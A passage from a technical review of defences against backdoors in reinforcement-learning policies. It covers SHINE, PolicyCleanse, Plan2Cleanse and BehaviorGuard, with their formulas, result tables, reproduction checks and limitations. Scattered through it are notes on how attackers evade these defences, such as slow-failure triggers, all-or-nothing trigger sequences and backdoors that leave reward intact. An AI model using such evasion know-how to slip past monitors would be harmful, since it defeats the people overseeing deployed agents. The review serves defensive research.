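All the selected steps share one mask, which helps separate the trigger from ordinary reasons for acting. A small fixed set of pixels can explain a policy's moves when it responds to a patch that always sits in the same corner, but not when it follows the ball, which is in a different place in almost every frame. But sharing one mask also limits the method to triggers that stay in one place.

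The reconstructed trigger T is the average value of the kept features over the selected steps. For an opponent-action trigger, SHINE finds an unbroken run of important steps in each episode and averages the kept features at each position in the run, which gives a short sequence of typical observations. This suits the trigger in these tests because an opponent standing still looks much the same every time. If the opponent made the trigger moves in different parts of the arena, the averages could fail to resemble any actual instance of the trigger.

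For perturbation triggers, a final filter rejects any reconstruction that covers too much of the observation. Yuan and colleagues suggest a limit of 5%. Their StarCraft triggers cover 5% of the features, so the limit there must have been higher; otherwise the filter might have rejected even a perfect reconstruction.

The objective also cannot distinguish between keeping and hiding a trigger pixel when the trigger is a patch of zeros, because both give the same masked observation. Yuan and colleagues state that their explanation still finds such a trigger, but the formula does not support this unless hidden pixels take a value other than zero. To handle these triggers in retraining, they fill the trigger region with average pixel values, blurred in case the trigger itself consists of averages. In Pong, the retrained policies scored 0.725 against a trigger of zeros and 0.727 against one of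 average pixels, nearly the same as in the standard test.

### Retraining against the attacker's own trigger

BIRD pastes its restored trigger into the game during retraining. SHINE's algorithm instead runs in the operating environment, where the agent encounters the attacker's real trigger, and uses the reconstruction only to sort states. It applies the mask to each new state and measures the distance between the result and T. If the distance is small, SHINE treats the state as triggered; otherwise, SHINE adds it to the clean set C. For a white 3×3 patch on a black corner, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance is 0 when the patch is present and 3 when it is absent, so any threshold between 0 and 3 works.

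Write π for the policy before retraining and π̂ for the retrained one. The retraining problem is

maximise over π̂:  L(π̂) = Σₛ ρ̂(s) Σₐ π̂(a|s) A(s, a)

subject to

K̂ = E[ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π̂(·|s)) ] ≤ ε over all states in the operating environment,

K = E[ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π̂(·|s)) ] ≤ ε over clean states.

Here ρ̂(s) is how often the agent visits state s in the operating environment. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Maximising L makes higher-reward actions more likely, including in triggered states, where the attacker's action usually brings less reward. The limit on K preserves the policy's ability to play when there is no trigger. Yuan and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and use PPO for the updates.

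The reconstruction therefore determines which behaviour SHINE protects. If SHINE wrongly includes a triggered state in the clean set, the limit on K preserves the backdoored action there. The limit does not protect the policy's behaviour in clean states that SHINE misclassifies as triggered.

### One symbol for two reference policies

The paper measures both KL divergences from π, but π can hardly mean the same policy in both. The algorithm defines π as the original, backdoored policy and uses it for the clean-state limit, which makes sense because the original policy plays well on clean states.

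If K̂ also used the original policy, the repair would be nearly impossible. Suppose the backdoored policy takes the attacker's action with probability 0.95 in triggered states, and a repaired policy should take it with probability 0.2. With two actions, the KL divergence in those states is 1.34. If the trigger appears in 10% of steps and nothing else changes, the average over all states is 0.134, which is about 13 times the limit.

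More likely, K̂ compares each new policy with the one from the previous round, as such limits usually do in policy-gradient training. That would limit the size of each update but not the total change over several updates. In this example, about four updates of the largest permitted size would complete the change. The paper doesn't specify which policy K̂ uses for comparison, so anyone implementing SHINE from its description has to choose.

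### What the two guarantees assume

Yuan and colleagues guarantee that retraining improves the policy's return in the poisoned environment and keeps the change in its return in the clean environment within a bound.

The first guarantee uses a standard result about policy-gradient updates. If η̂ is the return in the operating environment, then for some constant C

η̂(π̂) ≥ η̂(π) + L(π̂) − C · max KL(π ‖ π̂).

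Leaving the policy unchanged makes the right-hand side equal to η̂(π), so a policy that maximises it has a return at least as high as the old policy's, though not necessarily higher. This guarantee assumes exact advantages and uses the largest KL divergence in any state, whereas the algorithm estimates the advantages from samples and limits the average divergence.

This inequality does not include the trigger, so direct retraining with the same kind of update would have the same guarantee. The result therefore cannot explain why a reconstructed trigger should help.

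The reconstruction matters for the second guarantee, which is that the clean return changes by at most C times the largest KL divergence on clean states. BIRD relies on the same faulty inequality. SHINE's proof wrongly bounds the change in action probabilities by a multiple of the KL divergence instead of a multiple of its square root. A divergence of 0.01 in one state allows an action's probability to shift by up to √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points, and the effects of such shifts can build up over an episode.

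Even with the square root, the guarantee would hold only if SHINE sorted the states correctly and the clean states it found in the operating environment resembled those the agent would meet if no trigger ever appeared. The second condition could fail, because an agent that a trigger has just disrupted may spend much of its time in unusual positions.

In practice, the limit does protect clean play. When Yuan and colleagues relaxed ε from 0.01 to 0.05 in Pong, the clean score fell from 0.734 to 0.333, while the poisoned score fell just slightly, from 0.728 to 0.714. Only the poisoned score was insensitive to ε, though they conclude that SHINE is. Doubling the mask penalty λ did no harm, but tripling it cut the clean score to 0.522.

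### Results in the three settings

Yuan and colleagues tested the retrained policies over 1,000 games in each task:

| Task | Clean score, before → after | Poisoned score, before → after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 → 0.734 | −0.010 → 0.728 | 1.07 |
| Breakout | 22.33 → 25.35 | 16.40 → 28.63 | 2.06 |
| Space Invaders | 685.3 → 835.1 | 108.3 → 832.9 | 1.26 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 99.6% → 99.2% | 19.6% → 99.1% | 0.99 |
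| StarCraft, COMA | 96.3% → 97.0% | 62.0% → 92.3% | 0.88 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.8% → 49.5% | 17.9% → 48.2% | 0.95 |
| Sumo (humans) | 29.3% → 33.5% | 10.4% → 32.4% | 1.16 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 52.0% → 52.9% | 16.2% → 52.4% | 1.01 |

On these figures, SHINE repairs the policies in all three settings with almost no loss of performance in clean play. The Pong scores seem to run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If so, the repair raised the win rate when the trigger appears from about half to 86%.

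Five of the recovery rates are above 1, probably in large part because retraining also made up for ordinary training that the attack had disrupted. The same paper reports scores for policies trained with no backdoor: 836.4 in Space Invaders, 0.778 in Pong and 35.8% in Sumo. The backdoored policies were therefore weaker players from the start, and retraining brought them close to the level of policies trained without one. Measured against that level, the recovery rates are 1.00 in Space Invaders, 0.94 in Pong and 0.87 in Sumo.

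The Breakout result is weak evidence about backdoors. The policy with no backdoor scored 27.50 in the clean environment and 19.50 in the operating environment, a loss of 8.0 points, while the backdoored policy lost 5.9. If the patch distracts a policy with no backdoor at least as much, nobody can tell how much of the backdoored policy's loss came from the backdoor. Space Invaders is a much better test, since the policy with no backdoor lost less than one point there and the backdoored one lost 577.

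Yuan and colleagues also varied the trigger in Pong, using squares, crosses and equals signs in four sizes. The repaired policies scored between 0.548 and 0.818 in the poisoned environment, averaging 0.65, so the main result of 0.728 is somewhat better than typical. The scores followed no clear pattern, with a 4×4 square giving the lowest and a 5×5 square the highest. The spread is much wider than the ±0.027 the paper reports for repeats of the main experiment. Against TrojDRL's untargeted attack, the repaired Pong policy scored 0.530 with the trigger and 0.574 without it.

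In a harsher test, the trigger appeared at every step, which left no clean states to protect, so SHINE created artificial ones by masking out the reconstructed trigger. The poisoned scores were even higher than before, at 0.805 in Pong and 30.26 in Breakout, perhaps because the policy was retrained with the trigger present at every step. The clean scores fell to 0.705 and 20.38. The unrepaired policy scored 22.33 in clean Breakout, so this repair made normal play worse in that game.

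### What the step selection contributes

To test the first stage, Yuan and colleagues removed it and learned the mask from all the recorded states in Pong. After retraining, the policy scored 0.109 in the poisoned environment, compared with 0.728 for the full method. Direct retraining, which doesn't search for a trigger, did only slightly worse at 0.032.

Clean play suffered even more, scoring −0.023 without the step selection, compared with 0.680 for the unrepaired policy. A mask learned from all states is fitted mostly to ordinary moves, so it probably picked up features that matter in normal play. SHINE would then have sorted the states badly and protected the wrong ones. The ablation covers only one game, but the difference is too large to be noise.

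The search needs few failed episodes. With 100 failed and 900 successful episodes of Pong, the repaired policy scored 0.728 with the trigger present and 0.734 without it. With 20 failed and 180 successful episodes, it scored 0.698 and 0.709, and the reconstructed trigger was nearly as accurate. These tests used a fixed patch, which is the easiest case for a shared mask. Yuan and colleagues did not repeat them for opponent-action triggers, where the search has to find a whole sequence.

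### Using SHINE without a diagnosis

BIRD first tests whether a policy has a backdoor, and it sometimes flags one that doesn't. Yuan and colleagues suggest that users skip this test and apply SHINE to any policy they distrust. When they retrained policies without backdoors, clean win rates in the team and two-player games changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Scores fell from 27.50 to 26.27 in Breakout and from 0.778 to 0.769 in Pong, both within the reported error margins.

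SHINE's search and retraining together took 17 hours on Yuan and colleagues' hardware. On a newer graphics card, Yu and colleagues needed 4.80 hours for the search and 1.95 for retraining. That is reasonable for a policy that will run for months, but it's a long time to take over every downloaded policy.

### Adapting the method to StarCraft teams

In a StarCraft team, the trigger can affect several agents, and each sees only part of the battle. For QMIX, SHINE learns a mask for each agent's scoring function and then merges the reconstructed triggers. For COMA, it learns a mask from the central critic, which receives information about the whole battle. In both cases, SHINE then retrains every agent with the procedure described above, using QMIX's or COMA's training rule instead of PPO.

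The method recovered nearly all the lost wins for QMIX but somewhat fewer for COMA. The two teams fought on different maps and the trigger did much more damage to the QMIX team, so the gap may have nothing to do with the adaptation. Still, the mask is supposed to show which features determine an agent's action, and the critic is an indirect guide to this because it estimates values and does not choose actions. A backdoor that affected the agents' policies but not the critic's estimates would be harder to find this way.

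Using the critic also gives up one of SHINE's advantages over BIRD, since a seller can withhold the critic without affecting how the team plays. For QMIX, the paper does not explain how to turn the agents' scores into probabilities, which a defender must do before computing a KL divergence.

The first guarantee does not hold for a whole team either, because it assumes that everything outside the learning agent stays fixed. Retraining teammates at the same time violates this assumption. Retraining them one at a time would satisfy it, but Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

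### What SHINE needs from the attack

SHINE can start only after an attack has succeeded. Yuan and colleagues accept this because a quick repair prevents further damage. The method worked in Pong even when the trigger appeared in only 10% of steps, but 10% of a long game is still many steps. If an attacker used the trigger only once, at an important moment, the defender would have only one failure to study.

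SHINE retrains the policy in its operating environment, so the policy can learn to handle the trigger only if the trigger keeps appearing there. The researchers controlled the trigger in the experiments and kept it appearing, but a real attacker could stop using it once the repair began. The defender could then paste the reconstructed patch into the game, as BIRD does, but the repair would depend more heavily on the accuracy of the reconstruction. If the trigger were a set of opponent actions, the defender would need an opponent that can perform them.

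SHINE also works only if the attack lowers the return. If a backdoor sends a self-driving car to a hospital instead of a school, but the reward counts only safe and punctual driving, no episode looks like a failure, so the first stage has no failed episodes to analyze. Yuan and colleagues regard an attack that leaves the return intact as unsuccessful. This definition is reasonable for games, but it excludes some attacks that would worry a car's owner.

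SHINE also assumes one backdoor per policy and, for perturbation triggers, a small patch with a fixed shape and position. Yuan and colleagues tried to plant a moving patch in Pong, but the targeted attack lowered the score by only 30.3% and the untargeted one by 1.2%. They proposed learning a separate mask for each state and sliding the reconstructed trigger across the screen to look for matches, but did not test this on a working attack.

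Yu and colleagues did get a moving patch to work as a trigger, and SHINE's average recovery rate against it was 0.88. The rate was 0.72 against an attack that keeps its training rewards within the normal range, and 0.84 against a trigger consisting of a sequence of actions in cooperative games.

Yu and colleagues say these attacks hide the reward anomalies or complicate the trigger. Hidden anomalies explain BIRD's difficulties better than SHINE's, because SHINE uses games the agent lost after deployment, not the rewards it received in training. It remains unclear why SHINE struggled most with the second attack.

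Finally, the repair works only if the backdoor is in the policy network. Guo and Huang found that SHINE's step scores were just as good when the backdoor was hard-coded outside the network, with an average AUROC of 0.826 in Atari, because the first stage doesn't use the policy's internals. But retraining the network would leave that code in place, and it would still take over when the trigger appears.

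### Attempts to reproduce the results

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) tried to include SHINE as a baseline in *Plan2Cleanse*. This group, which is separate from the one behind BIRD, ran SHINE's official code for Atari and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author about the settings, but could not reach the published performance. They left SHINE out of their comparison and gave no scores for it, so it may have fallen slightly short or failed completely.

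A difference in the attack is unlikely to be the cause, at least in Breakout. In the *Plan2Cleanse* tests, the unrepaired policy scored 22.93 without the trigger and 16.25 with it, almost the same as Yuan and colleagues' 22.33 and 16.40. None of the four defences in the *Plan2Cleanse* tests scored above 21.46 with the trigger present, while SHINE's published score is 28.63.

Provable Defense did best of the four, although Yuan and colleagues had reported a score of just 2.5 for it. So two of the Breakout results in the SHINE paper, the high score for SHINE and the very low one for Provable Defense, do not match what another group found under similar conditions.

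Yu and colleagues list SHINE among the strongest defences, with an average recovery rate of 1.07 over eight tasks. Most of the scores behind that average seem to be Yuan and colleagues' own, converted to a new scale, rather than results from an independent reproduction. SHINE's poisoned Breakout score of 570.9 is the published 28.63 multiplied by 19.94, the same factor that links the two papers' clean scores. In Pong, You Shall Not Pass, Sumo and both StarCraft tests, the recovery rates match the original ones to two decimal places. The Breakout rate is lower, at 1.30 against the original 2.06, because Yu and colleagues' unrepaired policy did much worse with the trigger. The rates also differ in Space Invaders (1.38 against 1.26) and Run to Goal (0.85 against 1.01).

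Yu and colleagues' run times and tests on newer attacks cannot have come from the SHINE paper, so they probably did get the method to work. Those tests, with recovery rates from 0.72 to 0.88, are the best outside evidence that SHINE repairs policies. They suggest that SHINE is a useful defence, but they fall short of the nearly complete recovery in the original results, which no other group has clearly reproduced.

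## PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse: searching for an opponent's trigger actions

SHINE can approximately reconstruct an opponent's trigger, but only after the agent has lost games to it. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse look for the trigger before deployment by letting the defender control the opponent and search for moves that make the agent fail. PolicyCleanse then retrains the agent. Plan2Cleanse leaves the policy unchanged and overrides its actions when the opponent seems to be starting a known trigger.

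### Why there is no patch to find

Neural Cleanse and Provable Defense assume that the attacker has added something to the observation, but in the MuJoCo games the attacker adds nothing. A humanoid in Run to Goal observes 380 numbers, all physically correct while its opponent stands still. Wang and colleagues compare this to traffic, where another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera sees but can't make a landmark disappear.

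A patch also looks the same in every state, so a search can combine evidence from many screens. An opponent's action affects what the victim observes only through the rules of the game, so the same trigger moves produce different observations each time, depending on where the two bodies are and how the victim responds. Yu and colleagues leave the two-player columns of their comparison blank for Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, STRIP and Provable Defense.

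The defender has to search for a sequence of actions instead. Triggers in the PolicyCleanse tests are usually 25 steps long. If each of a humanoid's action values is limited to three levels, there are about 10²⁰³ possible sequences of that length. The defender therefore needs a way to tell whether its guesses are getting closer to the trigger.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to make the agent fail

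*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes that sign from the agent's reward. This group did not write EDGE, although its first author later co-wrote PolicyGuard. They found that an agent with an active backdoor collects much less reward than a healthy one, but that the gap takes about 40 steps to become clear.

Their method trains a second policy, the probing opponent, against the frozen agent. Each training episode has two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent acts for N steps, and its reward at each step is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. N is 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. In the observing phase, the opponent stands still for another 50 steps while the defender adds up the agent's reward. The opponent then receives a bonus of 1,000 if the agent has failed and a penalty of 1,000 if it has not. Its training objective is

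maximise over θ:  −Σₜ γᵗ R(t) + γᴺ B,

where θ stands for the opponent's parameters, R(t) is the agent's reward at step t of the performing phase, and B is the bonus or penalty. The opponent learns with PPO, the same algorithm that BIRD and SHINE use for retraining.

For humanoids, failure means falling over. An ant can lose without falling, so Guo and colleagues use an outlier rule like the one in Neural Cleanse. The defender runs the agent 500 times against a motionless opponent and records its negated return over 50 steps. The threshold is

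T = median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD.

Suppose the MAD is 5 and the agent usually earns 30 points in those 50 steps, so the median is −30. Then T is about −0.35, and the opponent's moves count as a trigger only if the agent earns 0.35 points or less afterwards.

This rule could miss a backdoor triggered by an opponent standing still, as in Wang and colleagues' original attack, because the backdoor would also be active in the reference runs and failure would look normal. The PolicyCleanse tests avoid this problem because each backdoored agent has its own random trigger actions. A defender could avoid it by using an opponent that moves randomly in the reference runs.

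### How reliably it finds a trigger

The starting positions affect whether a backdoor activates, so the defender trains several probing opponents, each with a different random seed for the environment. If any of them succeeds, the defender flags the agent. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each task and classified all of them correctly within 2,500 training iterations. That took about six hours per agent on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, although the first trigger usually appeared within two and a half hours.

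PolicyCleanse found that three seeds were enough to catch every backdoored agent, but later tests in Plan2Cleanse suggest using more. In those tests, PolicyCleanse's method had 1,000 episodes per seed and found a trigger in 59.5% of seeds for ants and 60.9% for humanoids. If seeds succeed or fail independently, three would catch about 94% of backdoored agents and five about 99%.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyCleanse on the harder task of telling whether the backdoor is active at a given step. Its AUROC averaged 0.718 over four two-player games, with a low of 0.617 for ants in Run to Goal and a high of 0.786 in You Shall Not Pass. They used only the first four steps after each trigger, while PolicyCleanse normally waits 50 steps before it judges, so the low score is weak evidence of how well it checks whole policies.

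An attacker who knows how PolicyCleanse works can evade it by making the triggered agent fail slowly. Guo and colleagues built such agents for all four games, and PolicyCleanse did not detect them. But this made the attack much weaker. The agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and in three of the games they failed about as often as clean agents that saw no trigger.

### Why moves near the trigger also work

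PolicyCleanse rarely finds the attacker's exact moves, but it can still succeed because a trained network also responds to moves that resemble the trigger. The backdoored Sumo agents responded so broadly that they often fell when the opponent did anything unusual, even before the probing opponent had learned anything.

Chen and colleagues measured how closely the triggers that Plan2Cleanse finds resemble the true ones. For humanoids, the average distance from the true trigger was 2.51 for found triggers and 3.70 for ordinary behaviour. For ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. The found triggers activate the backdoor but resemble the true trigger poorly, since they are only 21% to 32% closer to it than ordinary behaviour is.

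If a backdoor responded only to the exact trigger actions, near misses would have no effect and so couldn't guide the search. This may explain why PolicyCleanse's AUROC fell to 0.503 when Guo and Huang hard-coded the backdoor outside the network. They attribute the failure to the backdoor bypassing the policy's learned parameters, but that explanation is less likely because PolicyCleanse's search doesn't involve inspecting those parameters, and a hard-coded backdoor still makes the agent lose.

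A strong opponent can also beat a clean agent, so a failure alone doesn't prove a backdoor. PolicyCleanse reduces the risk of false alarms by giving the opponent little time to act and then making it stand still. It found no triggers in the clean agents.

### Unlearning the response

PolicyCleanse repairs the policy by unlearning, as Neural Cleanse does with classifiers, but it has to work out the correct actions itself. It starts from recorded episodes in which a found trigger made the agent fail. For the state at each step n, it replaces the agent's action with the one that leads to the highest return from there on:

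âₙ = argmax over a:  Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),  summed from t = n, with aₙ = a.

The defender finds these actions by policy-gradient training in the environment or, if a clean agent is available, uses the actions that agent would take in the same state. The defender then trains the backdoored policy to copy the corrected episodes, mixed with ordinary episodes from games against itself to preserve its normal play.

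The repair worked best with about 1,500 triggers in the humanoid games, while in the ant games the win rate fell when the defender used more than 1,000. The repair takes about two hours.

Guo and colleagues show the repaired win rates only in a bar chart, but they report in the text that PolicyCleanse beat fine-tuning on normal episodes by at least 3% in every game. Chen and colleagues give exact figures in their retest. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the unrepaired agent won 34.7% of games under the trigger, and PolicyCleanse raised this to 39.7%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so the repair recovered about 41% of the drop in win rate.

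### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of opponent moves

Plan2Cleanse searches directly with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method best known from Go programs, instead of using the probing network. Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is an action the opponent could take there. The value of a branch is the agent's negated return, so high values mark actions that hurt the agent.

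An opponent's joint movements are continuous, so no search can try every branch. Plan2Cleanse divides the possible actions into Voronoi cells, one for each action the search has already tried. Each cell contains every action closer to its tried action than to any other tried action. The search draws its next action from the whole range with a set probability, and otherwise from the cell of the best action so far.

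Suppose an opponent's action is a single number between 0 and 1. In some state the search has tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, with values of 2, 7 and 3. The best action is 0.4, and its cell runs from 0.25 to 0.60, halfway to each neighbour. The search draws 0.5 from this cell and simulates one step, in which the agent loses 1 point. It then plays on to a fixed depth, and the agent loses a further 8 points. With γ = 0.9, the value of the new action is

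1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

This is now the best action in that state, and its cell runs from 0.45 to 0.65. The next draw will probably come from this narrower range.

The search then passes the result back up the tree. Suppose the opponent's previous action, which led to this state, reduced the agent's score by 0.5 points. The value of that action rises from 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.88, so the search will return to this part of the tree more often.

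Ordinary tree search averages the results below a branch, whereas Plan2Cleanse keeps the highest. This helps it find triggers, because one harmful sequence among hundreds of harmless ones would barely change an average. But a branch can also get a high value if the agent falls by chance, so the defender replays each candidate sequence to check that it reliably causes the failure.

### Detection results

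Chen and colleagues tested the search on Run to Goal and on a simulated mobile network. The network policy assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power. A malicious phone can trigger the backdoor with a sequence of signal measurements, and a trigger counts if it disconnects another phone whose signal had been stable. Each method had up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds in which it found a trigger:

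| Task | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, backdoor activates easily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, backdoor activates sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, backdoor activates rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse has its largest advantage over PolicyCleanse, 61.4 percentage points, where the backdoor rarely activates. One reason may be that PolicyCleanse needs many successes to train its opponent, while Plan2Cleanse's tree search can build on a single one. For ants, PolicyCleanse's trained opponent did hardly better than random movement.

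The search also worked with poor reward signals. When the humanoid and ant agents received a reward only for winning or losing, the detection rate stayed close to 100%. Adding random noise to the rewards had little effect and caused no false alarms in 100,000 episodes.

The reported step counts are harder to interpret. For humanoids, Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, against 765 for PolicyCleanse. At ten steps per sequence, 46 steps cover fewer than five sequences, yet 1,000 random episodes found a trigger in only 3% of seeds. No search could learn enough from five attempts to do that much better than random. The average is probably the total number of steps divided by the total number of triggers found. Once the search has one trigger, it can quickly find many more in the same cell, so the first one likely takes much longer than the average.

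### Overriding the agent's action

During deployment, the defender checks whether each of the opponent's actions falls in a cell around a known trigger. If it does, Plan2Cleanse runs a short search from the current state, this time over the agent's own actions. Otherwise, the agent plays as usual.

For humanoids and ants, the search simulates 500 short continuations. One begins with the action the policy has chosen, and the others add a little random noise to the policy's actions for the first few steps, then follow the policy exactly. The agent then takes the first action of the continuation with the highest return, and the policy's weights do not change.

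The noise is small, so every alternative is close to what the backdoored policy would do. If the backdoor is already fully active, all the alternatives may still end in a fall. The method therefore has to intervene while the opponent is still performing the trigger.

In Run to Goal with humanoids, the override raised the win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%. Removing a backdoor should not make an agent better than a clean one, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead. Testing a clean agent with the same planning would show how much, but Chen and colleagues do not report that test.

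For ants, Plan2Cleanse reached only 31.3%, while PolicyCleanse reached 40.3%, even though Plan2Cleanse found triggers far more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that ant triggers have subtler effects. Another possible cause is that the search looks only four or five steps ahead, which may be too few to tell a losing ant from a winning one. Wang and colleagues found that an ant trained to lose quickly still took 223 steps on average, compared with 54 for a humanoid.

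In the network task, the override kept the average data rate above 11.5 GB/s, close to a clean policy's 12.1 GB/s. Each decision required about 50 simulated steps and took 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that kind of controller. A humanoid needs at least 2,000 simulated steps per decision. At the same speed, that would take about a second, far too slow for a robot that must keep its balance.

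### The same idea on Atari patches

When the trigger is a patch on an Atari screen, the search tree is only one step deep. Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 squares, paints over one at a time, and checks whether the policy's action changes. If exactly one square changes the action, that square receives a vote. The correct square received 14 of 15 votes in a test with a square patch and 35 of 50 in a test with a cross. The defender learns the trigger's location but not its appearance, and uses the location to decide when to search for a better action.

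| Defence | Pong, clean | Pong, poisoned | Breakout, clean | Breakout, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.033 | 22.93 | 16.25 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.867 | −0.037 | 8.22 | 6.45 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Provable Defense | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 1.000 | 0.950 | 22.93 | 20.50 |

Plan2Cleanse did about as well as BIRD and Provable Defense with the trigger present, and it was the only defence that did not reduce performance in clean play. Its recovery rate was 0.95 in Pong and 0.64 in Breakout. It did worse against larger patches, with its poisoned Pong score falling from 0.993 for a 3×3 patch to 0.753 for a 5×5 one.

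The scores for BIRD and Provable Defense need to be read with some caution, because each method's clean and poisoned results are identical, including the error margins. This could happen with Provable Defense if its filter removed the patch completely and both tests used the same random seeds. That explanation is less convincing for BIRD, which leaves the patch in the observation. Chen and colleagues may have entered one set of results twice.

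### What each method needs

| | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Only for the repair | Never |
| Simulator | Before deployment | Before and during deployment |
| Opponent's actions during deployment | Not needed | Needed at every step |
| Extra computation during deployment | None | 50 to 2,500 simulated steps per override |

Plan2Cleanse suits a user who can query a policy but not change it. However, it needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state, including the contents of the policy's memory if it has one. It must also observe the opponent's actions directly. A simulator provides them, but a real robot would have to infer the opponent's joint commands from how the opponent moves.

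PolicyCleanse is more practical for a user who has the weights, since the repaired policy runs on its own. Outside researchers have also tested its repairs. All the results for Plan2Cleanse come from its developers, and Guo and Huang left it out of their comparison because they considered it unsuited to their setting.

### Rare triggers and harm that the reward does not show

Neither search can prove that a policy is clean. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it with different seeds. This works if each run has a reasonable chance of success. At the 73.5% success rate for the hardest network backdoors, three independent runs would miss about 2% of them.

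Repetition helps much less if the trigger has no effect until it is complete. If a trigger lasts ten steps and a tenth of the possible actions work at each step, a random sequence succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If nine correct steps harm the agent no more than none do, the tree search and the probing opponent get no signal to guide them and do no better than chance. The good results so far depend on backdoors that respond to partial or approximate triggers. The override also protects only against triggers that the search has found.

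Like SHINE, both methods can miss a backdoor that leaves the reward intact, such as one that sends a self-driving car to the wrong destination. Chen and colleagues point out that the defender can search for any outcome the simulator can measure, as they did with falls and lost connections. Such a search would find the backdoor in the car if the defender checked the destination, but the defender has to decide in advance which kinds of harm to look for.

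## BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard: detecting abnormal behaviour without a trigger

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse find only the kinds of harm that the defender chose to search for. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard, both from 2026, don't require the defender to specify the harm or know what the trigger looks like. They record how an agent behaves when no trigger is present, then check the deployed agent for behaviour that doesn't fit the record. Neither changes the policy's weights. BehaviorGuard also replaces suspicious actions, while PolicyGuard only raises an alarm.

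### BehaviorGuard's drift score

BehaviorGuard works on the policy's action probabilities. For each action k, the defender takes the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the policy gives to that action in clean runs. At step t of a later game, where the policy gives action k the probability pₜₖ, the drift score is

Dₜ = ½ Σₖ ( (pₜₖ − μₖ) / σₖ )².

Suppose a Breakout policy has these statistics, and a trigger makes it stay still:

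| | Left | Right | Stay | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in clean runs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Ordinary step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Triggered step | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 27.6 |

Most of the second score comes from "stay", whose probability is seven standard deviations above its mean.

The score compares each step with the policy's average behaviour, not with what the policy normally does in that state, so it can miss triggers when a policy is very confident. If a policy always gives one of three actions a probability of 1, and uses each action equally often, every step has the same drift score of 1.5, with or without a trigger. The Atari policies in *TrojDRL* usually spread their probabilities over several actions, which suits the method better.

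An untargeted backdoor could also go undetected. If its trigger made the three probabilities in the table equal, the drift score would be only 0.41.

### From single steps to a verdict on a run

BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining the average drift score with a tail statistic, the share of steps whose drift scores are rare. It estimates the density of scores at each value and counts a step as rare if the density at its score is below a cut-off. The defender sets the cut-off at the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs, so about 50 of every 1,000 clean steps count as rare. If a brief trigger makes another 30 of those steps rare, the tail statistic rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

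BehaviorGuard converts both numbers to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations they lie above their clean averages, and combines them:

score = (z_drift + z_tail) / √2.

Z-scores of 2 and 3 give a combined score of 3.5. BehaviorGuard flags the run if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean-run scores. About one clean run in twenty will therefore raise a false alarm, so a defender should not reject a policy because of one flagged run.

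The published algorithm estimates the densities from the same run it is testing. A trigger that stayed on screen throughout would make high drift scores common in that run, so few of them would count as rare. Detection would then depend on the average drift.

Yu and colleagues found that backdoors spread out the drift scores in Atari policies but bunched them together in two-player policies, probably because the victim follows one fixed plan for losing. A test that flags only unusually high scores is poorly suited to bunched scores, so for two-player games BehaviorGuard also measures how much the estimated density changes from one step to the next.

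This addition raised the AUROC in the three two-player games from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raised the share of triggered episodes that BehaviorGuard caught from about half to about nine in ten.

### Replacing the action after five drifting steps

During play, BehaviorGuard marks a step as drifting if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. After five drifting steps in a row, and for as long as the drift lasts, it replaces the policy's action with a reference action at a probability of 0.5. In a cooperative team, it can respond to drift by replacing every agent's action, because one compromised agent can make the whole team fail.

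Waiting for five consecutive steps above the threshold greatly reduces false alarms. If clean steps were independent, five in a row would exceed it about once in 3.2 million tries. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real rate must be higher.

The wait also lets the first four triggered actions through. Guo and Huang observed that a triggered Atari policy fails only after at least seven consecutive bad steps, so a short delay is tolerable. There is a one-in-eight chance that BehaviorGuard also leaves the next three actions unchanged, which would make seven. If the trigger stays on screen, a run of seven unreplaced actions will occur about once every 254 steps on average.

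The reference actions are the weakest part of the design. For each time step, the defender stores the most common action at that step in clean runs, and BehaviorGuard uses it for any correction at that step. A correction at step 300 of a Breakout game therefore plays the usual action for step 300, wherever the ball is. If the ball is falling on the left and the stored action is "right", the correction loses a life.

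### BehaviorGuard's results in the three settings

Yu and colleagues tested the method over 1,000 episodes of each task, against the usual three attacks:

| Task | Clean score, before → after | Poisoned score, before → after | Recovery rate |
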